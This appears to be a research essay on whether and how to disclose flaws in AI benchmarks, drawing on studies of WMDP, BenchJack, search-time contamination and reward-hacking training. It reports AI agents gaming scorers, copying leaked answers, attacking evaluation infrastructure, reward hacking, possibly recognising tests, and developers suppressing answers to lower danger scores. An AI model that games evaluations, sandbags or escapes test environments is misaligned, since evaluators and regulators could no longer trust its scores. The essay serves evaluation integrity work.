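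| Publication | Information about the key |
|---|---|
| One exact total score | At most 10.3 bits |
| The labels on the 405 exploitable items | 810 bits |
| Llama 3.3's right-or-wrong mark on every item | About 1,631 bits |
| The key itself | 2,546 bits |

A research group that guarded its exploitability labels but released a response matrix would therefore have protected the less revealing of the two.

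Item-difficulty estimates are another common product of these tables. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, calculated them for all 1,273 WMDP biology questions, using answers from 29 models. They estimated the probability that a model gives the safe response to an item as:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's overall level of safety, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. On WMDP the safe response is a wrong answer, because a right one shows hazardous knowledge. A "difficult" item is therefore one that most models get right, the reverse of the usual meaning.

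The information an item provides about a model is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the item's discrimination and *P* is the model's probability of passing it. It is greatest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail, and at that point an item with twice the discrimination provides four times the information. In the study, discrimination varied more among the items in WMDP biology than among those in any of the other five benchmarks, and a small number of items provided much of the information.

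That makes it possible to shorten the test. Spagliardi and colleagues used a method that chooses each model's next question from its earlier answers. With 78 questions per model, or 6% of the set, the method ranked ten models not used in the calibration in nearly the same order as the full test did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But 78 questions chosen at random did almost as well, at 0.86, so selecting the items helps less than the variation in discrimination suggests. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that difficulty and discrimination depend on which models took the test.

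Knowing which items discriminate best would not help a developer much on the full benchmark, because each item counts for only 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.3 on a 78-item test scored as a simple percentage. Spagliardi and colleagues also tried fixed short tests, which are easier to reuse than a different selection for every model. An evaluator who adopted and published one would save money, but a developer could then cheat by targeting far fewer items.

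### What anyone can recompute

The strongest argument against worrying about labels is that anyone can make them for a public benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues described their method, and the models and questions are free to download. The shortcuts are also easy to find, because a choice-only test yields scores about twice as high as guessing.

The choice-only audit would cost about one dollar. Three models each answer 1,273 items, for a total of 3,819 answers. The estimate uses the average price per answer from Spagliardi and colleagues, who spent about $100 running 29 models on WMDP biology and a much larger safety test, and collected roughly 370,000 answers in a day.

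A developer doesn't need those three models either. It could run its own model on the options alone to find which items that model can pass without the question. For someone who wants to manipulate the model's score, this is better information than a published list based on Llama and OLMo. Publishing the labels would save them about a dollar and an afternoon's work, or nothing in the case of WMDP biology, whose labels are already online.

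The argument is convincing for labels that a program can generate from public material, but weaker when experts have reviewed the items. At ten minutes an item, checking the 405 flagged items would take one reviewer almost 70 hours, and the reviewer would need to know the biology. A reader who downloads the finished labels gets the results without needing that time or knowledge.

But the labels would mostly help people who want accurate scores, because an evaluator needs to know which items are sound in order to keep them. Someone trying to lower a score can suppress any item that the model currently passes, and it makes little difference whether a few of those are sound. An expert-approved list would help that person mainly by making the excuse about shortcuts easier to believe.

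The argument fails when the answer key is private. An outsider can rerun the models and see where they agree, but can't tell whether their answers are right. Only someone with the key can produce the labels, and each item labelled exploitable would confirm an answer that the benchmark's maintainers meant to keep secret.

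## Who could use a published weakness

A publication's marginal uplift is what a reader can do with it that they couldn't do before. Publishing labels for a test with a private answer key can help someone cheat, but labels for WMDP biology would only save them about a dollar.

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) use similar reasoning to decide which skills an AI test should cover. Their example is a software developer who wants to attack the power plant or other infrastructure where they work. The developer already knows the network, so an AI system that is good at researching a target from outside would add little, but one that can move undetected between machines could add a lot. Help with the research would be much more useful to an outsider.

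A publication about a flawed benchmark can give four levels of detail. A total gives the number of exploitable items. A flaw class describes the kind of fault, such as right answers that tend to be longer than wrong ones. An item label marks a specific item as exploitable. A working exploit is a program, prompt or set of answers that passes without the capability being tested. The table shows what each level could add when the questions and answers are already public.

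| Reader | Total | Flaw class | Item labels | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who wants a low score | A reason to dismiss a high score | A more specific excuse | A list of items to suppress | Support for the excuse |
| Developer who wants a high score | Almost nothing | A shortcut to train for | Little beyond the answer key | A pass on every affected task |
| Person seeking hazardous knowledge | Nothing | Nothing | A hint about which questions need real knowledge | Usually nothing |
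| AI model | At most a slight push towards shortcuts | A shortcut to try | The items on which to try it | Something to copy |
| Evaluator or regulator | A warning about the score | A check to run on other tests | A corrected score | Proof of the flaw and a way to test the repair |

### Developers

A developer that wants a low danger score needs little help, because it can suppress the model's answers to any items. Labels add a few points to the drop and make it easier to explain away. The other levels of detail only help the developer excuse a high score. It can cite the published total and call the benchmark unreliable, or cite the flaw class and say the model was reacting to the wording. An exploit makes the excuse more convincing by showing that a program with no knowledge of biology can pass.

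Unlearning experiments have shown that a developer can deliberately train a model to score lower on WMDP, but they can't show whether any company has done this to mislead anyone.

Other developers may want a high score on the same kind of test. CSIS points out that the skills that make AI good at breaking into software can also protect software, and lists security tools from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A company selling such a tool could advertise a strong result on a test of hacking skill. If the answers are public, the company can train on them, so labels give it almost no further help. An exploit is more useful when the model has to carry out a task and a program checks the result, because there may be no answer to memorise and one flaw in the scorer can affect every task.

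People have gamed ordinary leaderboards for high scores, as the Kaggle entrant did by extracting hidden answers from reported scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, say someone could also deliberately leak a benchmark online so that AI agents find it while taking the test. They mention this as a way to misuse their research and don't report a case of it.

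### People looking for hazardous knowledge

Someone who wants to build a weapon would be most interested in the items that a label file marks as sound, since those questions require real knowledge. On WMDP, these labels would be of little help, because the multiple-choice questions are only proxies for hazardous knowledge and are already public, along with their answers.

A benchmark built from real laboratory protocols would be more of a concern. Experts who labelled its items would in effect sort reliable instructions from unreliable ones, and a list of the sound items would give readers the results. Even then, some people would gain much more than others. CSIS describes a study in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and recovered 16 that worked. They needed specialist models, DNA synthesis and extensive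 laboratory screening. A team with those resources could save time with a list of reliable protocols, but a novice would still lack the laboratory.

A working exploit is useless to most of these readers because it only gets a model past a scorer. Cyber tests are a possible exception, since an attack on the software that runs a test might also work on other systems that use that software. The concern about people seeking hazardous knowledge is inferred from how benchmarks work, and it is much weaker for WMDP than for a set of real protocols.

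### AI models that meet the publication in training

AI models can read a report on a benchmark's flaws, and software disclosure has no comparable reader. The report can end up in the training data of models later tested on that benchmark, or a model with web access can find it during the test.

If the report contains items and answers, a model may memorise them, which is ordinary contamination. A general description doesn't allow that, but it might make the model more inclined to look for shortcuts. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested whether descriptions alone can have this effect. Reward hacking means earning a high reward while violating the intent of the request. The 2025 study, which its Anthropic team calls preliminary, worked as follows:

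1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two large collections of fictional documents. One claimed that Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance, and the other that it never does. Both discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it.
2. The team trained several base models on one collection or the other. The "always" collection had 149.9 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the "never" collection had 92.3 million.
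3. The models then did tasks that tempted them to cut corners, such as writing a glowing review of a mediocre product. They could reason first in a scratchpad that, according to their instructions, no overseer would see.
4. The team repeated the tests after further training of the kind that turns a base model into an assistant.

The table gives the results from before that further training for XL (the largest model in an internal series) and a base version of Claude Haiku.

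| Model and behaviour | No added documents | "Never" documents | "Always" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| XL, reasoning about how to get reward | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Haiku, reasoning about how to get reward | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

Both collections used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so their different effects probably come from what the documents claimed. But the XL model also reasoned more about reward after training on the "never" documents. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of those documents discussed how to maximise reward while recommending honesty. The pattern also didn't hold at every model size. The "always" documents did not increase reward hacking in the second-largest model of the series, and the team doesn't know why.

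Serious cheating stayed rare. After light training in answer format only, Haiku models trained on the "always" documents tried to tamper with the grading code in 0.09% of cases on programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for models without the added documents. More realistic assistant training reduced the rate to zero or close to zero. Some milder effects remained, including a tendency to flatter the user's political views.

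The training may have hidden part of the effect without removing it. In one follow-up, the team further trained models that showed very little reasoning about reward, this time rewarding cheating. Those that had earlier trained on the "always" documents then reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes later Anthropic research in which standard training only partly corrected a misaligned model, which seemed well behaved in conversation but not when programming. However, that model had learned to reward hack rather than only reading about it.

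*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the 2025 study as a reason for caution about publishing new ways AI could cause harm. It also gives reasons not to worry too much, and the most persuasive is the amount of text involved. Most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens, about as much text as 4,400 papers of 10,000 words each. The Anthropic team also put all of its documents together at the end of the initial training, where they would have an unusually strong effect. One paper that reports a total or a class of flaw, mixed in with everything else on the web, is very unlikely to change how a model behaves. The study is weaker evidence about working exploits, because its documents deliberately left out demonstrations.

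A detailed publication might also help a model recognise a test. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) count evaluation gaming by the model as one of seven kinds of risky behaviour. They wrote more than 1,000 scenarios that never mention testing and ran them on 11 open models. The rate of risky behaviour for all seven kinds combined ranged from 14.45% to 72.72%. Newer generations of models did much better, but Kumarage and colleagues suspect that some of them may have recognised the test and adapted. They released the scenarios, so future models may have trained on them, which would make a low rate even harder to interpret.

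### AI models that search during the test

A model can find a publication through search much sooner than it can learn about it in training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's public web training data ran up to May 2025, nine months before its release. A flaw published in summer 2025 could reach the model mainly through search.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI agents find copies of the test they are taking. They ran three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks and checked the agents' sources for copies of the questions and answers on Hugging Face. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert-written questions, the agents found a copy for about 3.4% of questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, a graduate-level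 science test. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer and then replaced it with the one in the copy it had found.

The questions with copies might just have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran those questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Only 3.4% of the questions had copies available, so the drop would change a total score by half a point at most. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

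Wang and colleagues looked more closely at how much different kinds of material help. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions and estimated a hazard ratio for each kind of material. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given step, the agent is twice as likely to reach the right answer if it has already found the material.

| What the agent found | Hazard ratio, lowest to highest of the six sets |
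|---|---|
| A search result from a site that hosts or names the benchmark | 0.45 to 1.06 |
| The question, without its answer | 0.64 to 2.99 |
| The question and its answer | 2.20 to 8.92 |

Finding a page with the answer helped the agent a great deal. On MedMCQA, the set with the most leaks, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time at the step where it found such a page and 79% of the time one step later. Finding the benchmark's site did not help, and on most of the sets it was associated with a lower chance of success, probably because an agent stuck on a hard question searches for longer and comes across more sites.

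A paper that gives only a total and the type of flaw offers an agent little more than the first row of the table, but printing items with their answers offers the third row. *Deep Ignorance* printed four WMDP items in full, but those four, out of 1,273, can change a score by only 0.3 points. Item labels don't match any of the three rows, so the study can't show how much an agent would gain from finding them.

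Wang and colleagues estimate the largest effect on a total score at 4%, for 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's score on the whole set (24.8%) and its score on the questions where no benchmark site turned up (20.8%), but those questions may have been harder or easier than the rest. Unless the detection method missed some pages, the agent found one with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, which would account for two points at most. MedMCQA gives a better estimate because it has far more leaks. The agent found the answers to about a quarter of its questions and got about 95% of those right, compared with 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaks added about 2.5 points.

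How much a model gains from leaked answers also depends on how many questions it can answer without them. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, another of the medical sets, and it visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the 60 leaked answers raised its score by at most two points.

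Anthropic corrected its scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, after an improved detection system flagged 11 questions that a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the questions again. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. When Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents got only five of 11 flagged questions right, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The leaks seem to have helped the weaker model more, though 11 questions per model is a very small sample. For the versions that used a single agent, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers wrong without running the questions again, which may have lowered those scores too far.

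METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during a cyber test. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents had drawn conclusions about the scorer from the benchmark's published paper.

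Models have used published material to do better on real tests, and an experiment has shown that descriptions of cheating can encourage models to cheat. In the search studies, the leaks raised scores, which on a dangerous-capability benchmark would mean a false alarm. A model that used a published flaw to hide a dangerous capability would instead lower its score, and the search studies offer no direct evidence of that.

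Turning off web access would prevent lookups, but Gekker and colleagues point out that it also makes a cyber test less realistic, because real attackers are online. With access on, a model may find a known software flaw by searching for it, and the result then doesn't show whether the model can discover new flaws or only use known ones.

### Evaluators and regulators

Evaluators and regulators have to turn a score into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a company may release a model. Gekker and colleagues add that false alarms can also do harm later. If a test is too strict, people may no longer trust it when a real danger appears.

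How much detail a regulator needs depends on how it uses the score. If experts weigh the score alongside other evidence, the number of flawed questions and the type of flaw may be enough, because the experts can give the score less weight. If a fixed threshold triggers the decision, someone has to recompute the score, which requires knowing which questions are flawed. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, scored 52.8% on all the WMDP biology questions and 43.2% on the robust subset. Under a hypothetical limit of 50%, it would fail on the full set and pass on the subset. The regulator couldn't simply accept the pass, because the limit was meant for the full set and would need resetting too. Gekker and colleagues want everyone to agree on thresholds before testing begins, since a dispute does more damage once the results are in. A correction is therefore much easier to use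 if the regulator has it before the model is scored.

A working exploit lets evaluators confirm that the flaw is real and later check that a repair has worked. Anthropic's revised scores show that evaluators act on this kind of information, even if the correction makes their own product look slightly worse.

Learning about a type of flaw may help evaluators more than anyone else, because they can check other benchmarks for it. An evaluator who learns that some answers in WMDP could be guessed by picking long options can look for the same problem in a test that outsiders never see. Evaluators who trust a benchmark may never think to look for shortcuts until they read about one, while a developer who wants to cheat already has a reason to look.

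## The case for full publication and the case for withholding

Researchers who find a flaw in a benchmark can publish everything, including working exploits, or warn people without explaining how to cheat. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discloses nearly everything. The researchers built BenchJack, an automated tool that searches for ways to score points without doing the tasks, and ran it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The benchmarks measure general capabilities rather than dangerous ones, but the study is a good test of what openness can achieve.

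### What BenchJack found

BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. The team used Claude Code, from Anthropic.

1. The agent maps the benchmark, including how the scorer works and where it reads material that a tested model could have altered.
2. It checks for eight classes of flaw and records which tasks each flaw affects.
3. It writes an exploit, runs it, and revises it to pass as many tasks as possible.

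The exploit has to start the benchmark the official way, with an ordinary agent. It can't alter the benchmark before the run, and it can use only the information and actions a model would have during the test. Without these rules, the tool could "break" any benchmark by editing the scorer.

| Flaw class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the scoring |
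| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers during the run |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs the agent's text as if it were part of its own program |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer contains instructions that sway an AI judge |
| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts any answer that happens to contain the right words |
| Logic gaps | The scorer skips a check or treats an error as a pass |
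| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer relies on results that the agent could have forged |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access to the computer or the internet than the task needs |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws across the ten benchmarks. On nine of them, its exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the exploit passed 300 of 903 tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the exploits show what is possible, not what models do in ordinary runs, and that a model might struggle to devise some of them on its own.

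The team then had a second coding agent patch each benchmark. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But BenchJack found new exploits when it audited the patched versions, and only four of the ten patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The table lists seven of the benchmarks. The first exploit had passed nearly every task on all seven.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks still hackable after one round of patches |
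|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | 6% |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing software | 23% |
| NetArena | Managing networks | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 80% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | Working from a command line | 95% |

(The Terminal-Bench figure is less certain than the rest, because the team counts 89 tasks in one part of the paper and 241 in another.)

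Further rounds of patching and re-auditing helped the benchmarks that had started with better designs. After three rounds, AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro were below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld were at zero. BenchJack found no further exploits in those last two, but a different tool or a patient person still might.

According to the BenchJack team, the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the agent could access the material the scorer reads. Patches mostly worked when the agent and scorer ran separately, but when they shared an environment, the agent could usually get around any code change, and only a redesign would help.

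The team released the tool and the exploit code, along with a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers, and described how the later exploits got past the patches. They do not appear to say whether they told the benchmarks' maintainers first. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), which covers an earlier audit by the same team, mentions no private notice either. Advance notice would have been especially useful for the flaws that let a tested agent run code on the evaluator's machine. Those are ordinary security holes, which are usually handled through coordinated disclosure.

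Wang, Li and colleagues recognise that people could use BenchJack to inflate leaderboard scores or attack the computers that host benchmarks. They believe the release does more good than harm because designers can find and fix flaws early. Their experiments show that designers can do this for some benchmarks, but do not measure how much the release helps cheats.

### The argument for publishing everything

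The case for full publication has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A flawed score misleads the people who rely on it now.
2. Maintainers fix flaws only under public pressure.
3. Capable adversaries will find the flaws anyway.
4. Nobody should trust a claim that nobody can check.
5. Researchers should therefore publish everything they find, at once.

Misleading benchmark scores do harm because, as Buntz points out, companies quote scores in press releases, investors use them to justify valuations, and engineers use them to choose models. The BenchJack paper gives the example of IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history of the software it was meant to fix. Excluding those answers lowers its score to about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

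But readers don't need exploit code to stop trusting a benchmark score. For most of them, a quick warning that gives the type of flaw and the number of affected tasks would be enough, though a regulator with a fixed threshold would need more. The harm to current users is a much stronger reason to publish quickly than to publish every detail.

There is little evidence that maintainers need public pressure to act. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks. More than half contained implementation flaws, and the developers of 80% of them had not acknowledged the benchmarks' design weaknesses. That suggests maintainers rarely disclose weaknesses unprompted, but it doesn't show that publicity makes them act. No study appears to have compared how quickly maintainers respond to private and public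 reports.

Publication has had mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues published their findings about WMDP's biology questions in 2025, yet the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* still used the full set in 2026. The developers of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, closed several loopholes and described them publicly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then announced that it would adopt the changes. Publication clearly helped the repair spread in that case, whatever had prompted the repair. Someone who finds a weakness can also put pressure on the maintainers without publishing immediately, by giving them a deadline.

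Adversaries can find many flaws on their own. An off-the-shelf coding agent found BenchJack's exploits with little human help, and anyone could have set up a similar search. Sometimes the model under test finds the flaw. CAISI searched its evaluation logs and found that several models, including Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, had passed CVE-Bench tasks without exploiting the intended vulnerability. CAISI's version of the benchmark isn't public and includes some private tasks, but that secrecy didn't prevent the cheating.

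*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where an attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University relied on the idea of counterfactual possession when they replicated the model and published their version to show that the delay was pointless.

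Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should consider attackers of every ability, not only the most capable. The people who gain most from publication are in a "Goldilocks zone" where they can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A large AI company could find a scorer's flaws without help. A small firm selling a modified open model might never have looked for them, but it can now run a version of BenchJack with one command. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

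If someone trying to cheat on a benchmark can find its flaws with a coding agent, so can its maintainer, who then has less need for someone else's worked exploits. Telling the maintainer that such searches work may be more useful than supplying the results.

The strongest premise in the case for full publication is that people should be able to check a claim. A coding agent compiled the list of 219 flaws, and the working exploits confirm only the flaws they use. The paper's detail also lets readers catch mistakes. Wang, Li and colleagues write in their summary that all four successfully repaired benchmarks were nearly 100% hackable at the start, but the figure for AgentBench in their appendix is about a third. Someone who read only the summary would overestimate how much the repair improved AgentBench.

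*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) shows how withholding details limits outside scrutiny. The study tested AI agents on software vulnerabilities that were not yet public. The researchers reported the vulnerabilities privately and, while disclosure was pending, left the targets, exploit instructions, patches and raw logs out of their public release. Readers can reproduce the totals from anonymised results, but the researchers acknowledge that outsiders have limited ability to rerun the experiment. Readers also can't check how the team marked a particular attempt. Full publication would solve that problem, but letting a trusted outsider examine the material in private might also solve it.

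### The argument for withholding

The opposite case also has four premises:

1. Nobody can take back a publication.
2. A repair can't correct past scores or change models that people have already downloaded.
3. Details make gaming cheaper.
4. Public test items soon end up in training data.
5. Researchers should therefore keep the details private.

A team that withholds can always publish later, while a team that publishes has no such choice. This is a reason to wait only if waiting will reduce the danger. Suppose that leaving a score uncorrected costs *c* per month and the team waits *t* months. Let *p*₀ be the chance that publishing now leads to harmful gaming, *p*₁ the chance if the team publishes after the delay, and *h* the harm that the gaming would cause. Waiting is worthwhile if:

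*c* × *t* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *h*

If the maintainers use the delay to repair the scorer, *p*₁ may be far below *p*₀. BenchJack's results suggest that a short delay would achieve this for WebArena but not for Terminal-Bench, where nearly every task was still hackable after the first patches. For a benchmark like Terminal-Bench, a delay helps little unless the maintainers redesign or withdraw the test. Telling users at once that the score is unreliable lowers *c*, so the team can justify withholding the details for longer.

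Staying silent can be just as permanent, if a misleadingly low score leads a developer to release an open-weight model.

Past scores are a difficulty because fixing a flaw in a benchmark improves only future runs. A software company's customers are protected once they install an update, but the number in last year's safety report remains until someone reruns the model or rescores its saved answers.

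This supports a public warning more than secrecy. Nobody can game a test that a model has already taken, so publishing the flaw can't make an old score less accurate, though it may give the developer an excuse to dismiss a high one. News that a freely available model is more dangerous than its score suggested might also attract people who want to misuse it. But people defending against misuse need the same news, and they have no other way to learn that they should take precautions.

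The claim that details make gaming easier is well supported for exploits. Buntz reports METR's finding that models gamed every attempt at certain tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research work, when they could see how the scorer worked. Those tasks may have been easier to game for other reasons, but a model that can read the scorer doesn't have to guess what it will accept. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) do not publish the attacks in their test of how well models resist manipulation, partly out of concern about releasing usable attack techniques.

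How much work publication saves a cheat depends on what the researchers publish. Labels for WMDP's biology questions would save almost none, but a BenchJack exploit could save a full audit, which Wang, Li and colleagues describe as potentially costly for large benchmarks. Once the exploit code is public, copying it takes almost no effort. A description of the type of flaw would save an amount of work between these two, because the cheat would still have to find an instance of the flaw and get an exploit working.

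Public items also lose their value as models learn the answers or look them up. On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 got an answer from an online write-up and one in which o3, another OpenAI model, did so. People had posted write-ups of many of the challenges after the original competitions, and many of them probably didn't know the tasks would be used to test AI.

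Those cases are a good reason to keep unpublished items and answers private. They are a much weaker reason to withhold flaw classes or totals, which contain no answers. Withholding also cannot protect items that are already public, like WMDP's.

### When publication favours defenders

Flaws differ in how well people can defend against them, a difference missing from both arguments. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether an effective defence exists, and how easily that defence can spread. For software flaws, all three considerations usually favour publication, because the flaws are fairly easy to find, developers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it.

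Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems, which let one key open every door in a building. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out the master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was for each building to give up its master-key system. Locksmiths accused the researcher of acting irresponsibly. He had followed the customs of his own field, computer security, where flaws are easier to repair than they are in locks.

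Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about AI research in general, not about benchmarks. The table compares their account of software flaws with four kinds of benchmark flaw. The benchmark rows are inferred from their questions.

| Flaw | Would attackers find it anyway? | Is there a good repair? | How does the repair spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Often | Usually a patch | Automatic updates |
| Scorer flaw, with the agent kept separate | Often | Patches, perhaps over several rounds | Evaluators install the new version |
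| Scorer flaw, with a shared environment | Often | A redesign | Evaluators switch to what is almost a new test |
| Exploitable items in a public test | Yes, at very little cost | Removing or rewriting the items | Developers adopt the new set |
| Labels that reveal a private answer key | Not without the key | New items | The key's holder replaces them |

Publication looks safest for a scorer flaw that maintainers have time to patch first. It also looks fairly safe for exploitable items in a public test, because attackers gain little from it. Withholding looks better for a private answer key, because attackers couldn't have found it themselves and the only repair is to write new questions.

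Even a good fix depends on people changing their habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The trick worked because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, a useful habit that is very hard to "patch". People rely on benchmark scores in safety reports in a similar way. A maintainer might correct the file in an afternoon, while customers and officials keep quoting the old number for months. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

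Cryptographers plan for disclosure when they design a system. In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system".

For a benchmark, the key would be a held-out set of items and answers, and everything else could be public, including the scorer's code. A private test fails this standard if the right answer is usually the longest option, because anyone who learns the pattern can raise a model's score without seeing the questions. The principle can't protect WMDP's public set from a developer who trains on the answers, because no part of that set is secret.

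BenchJack's re-audits tested the same idea in practice, because the tool could read each patched benchmark before attacking it. Patches that put the scorer's evidence beyond the agent's reach generally worked. Many that checked for particular signs of cheating failed because the new exploit avoided those signs. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore good advice for designing a test, but it isn't a reason to publish the flaws of a test that already depends on secrecy, just as it wouldn't be a reason to publish the weaknesses of a bad cipher still in use.

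### What carries over to dangerous-capability benchmarks

All of BenchJack's exploits raised scores, which on a dangerous-capability benchmark would cause a false alarm. The greater worry is a falsely low score that helps a developer release an unsafe model. A model can get such a score without any exploit, by giving wrong answers or leaving tasks unfinished, even if the scorer is perfect. Publishing BenchJack-style exploits therefore adds little to this danger, and fixing the flaws does little to reduce it.

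Repairing a benchmark without disclosing the change can create false reassurance. For example, a model might pass 30 of the 100 tasks in a cyber benchmark by skill and another 20 through a loophole. After the maintainers close the loophole, the model's score drops from 50% to 30%. If a developer then tests a slightly more capable successor and it scores 35%, anyone who compares that with the published 50% will think that the danger has fallen. Readers can avoid this mistake if they know that the test changed and how many tasks the flaw affected, even if they don't know how the loophole worked.

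Shevlane and Dafoe point out that greater potential harm magnifies both the benefits and the harms of disclosure, so higher stakes don't automatically favour publishing or withholding.

Publishing exploit code is riskier for cyber tests than for multiple-choice ones. Evaluators run cyber tests on models chosen for their hacking skill, and a flaw that lets an agent run code on the scorer's machine could give such a model a way out of the test environment. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that agents will put great effort into learning about a scorer. A team that finds this kind of flaw has good reason to tell the maintainers privately and wait for a fix before publishing, even if it would disclose a weak answer-matching rule the day it found one.

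NIST (2025), the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, encourages evaluators to look for cheating and share what they find so that others can improve their benchmarks. CAISI did this for its own cyber tests, publishing counts of the cases it found and excerpts from the logs, but it kept some of its CVE-Bench tasks private. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. On Cybench, every model tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded.

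## Deciding how much detail to release

CAISI's counts and log excerpts are one of many compromises between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table lists seven levels of detail at which a flaw in a benchmark can be disclosed.

| What researchers publish | What a reader can check | What the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Whether a safety report relies on the affected test | That the flaw is serious |
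| Its class | Whether other tests have the same fault | That it affects many items |
| The share of items affected | How far a published score could fall | Where in that range the corrected score lies |
| Corrected scores | Whether models change places or cross a threshold | That the researchers dropped the right items |
| A sanitised example, with hazardous content removed | Whether the fault looks as described | That the example is typical |
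| A label on every item | Each judgement, and the corrected scores if the key is public | That the method can tell shortcuts from knowledge |
| A working exploit | Whether the flaw is real, and whether a repair stops it | That models use the flaw in ordinary runs |

The share of affected items is more useful than it looks, because a reader can combine it with a published score. CWM scored 78.1% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, and 405 of those are exploitable. If CWM passed all 405, its score on the other 868 would be:

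(0.781 × 1,273 − 405) / 868 ≈ 67.9%

That is the lowest its corrected score could be. The highest likely value is 78.1%, since models usually do at least as well on exploitable items as on the rest. By the same calculation, its nearest rival, Qwen3-Coder, probably has a corrected score between 75% and 83%. The two ranges overlap, so readers can't tell from the share alone whether Qwen3-Coder's five-point lead comes from knowledge or shortcuts, and would need the corrected scores to find out.

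More detail doesn't always mean more risk. On a test with public questions and a private answer key, a note that the right answer is usually the longest option would be more useful to a cheater than a corrected score.

### The MLCommons policy

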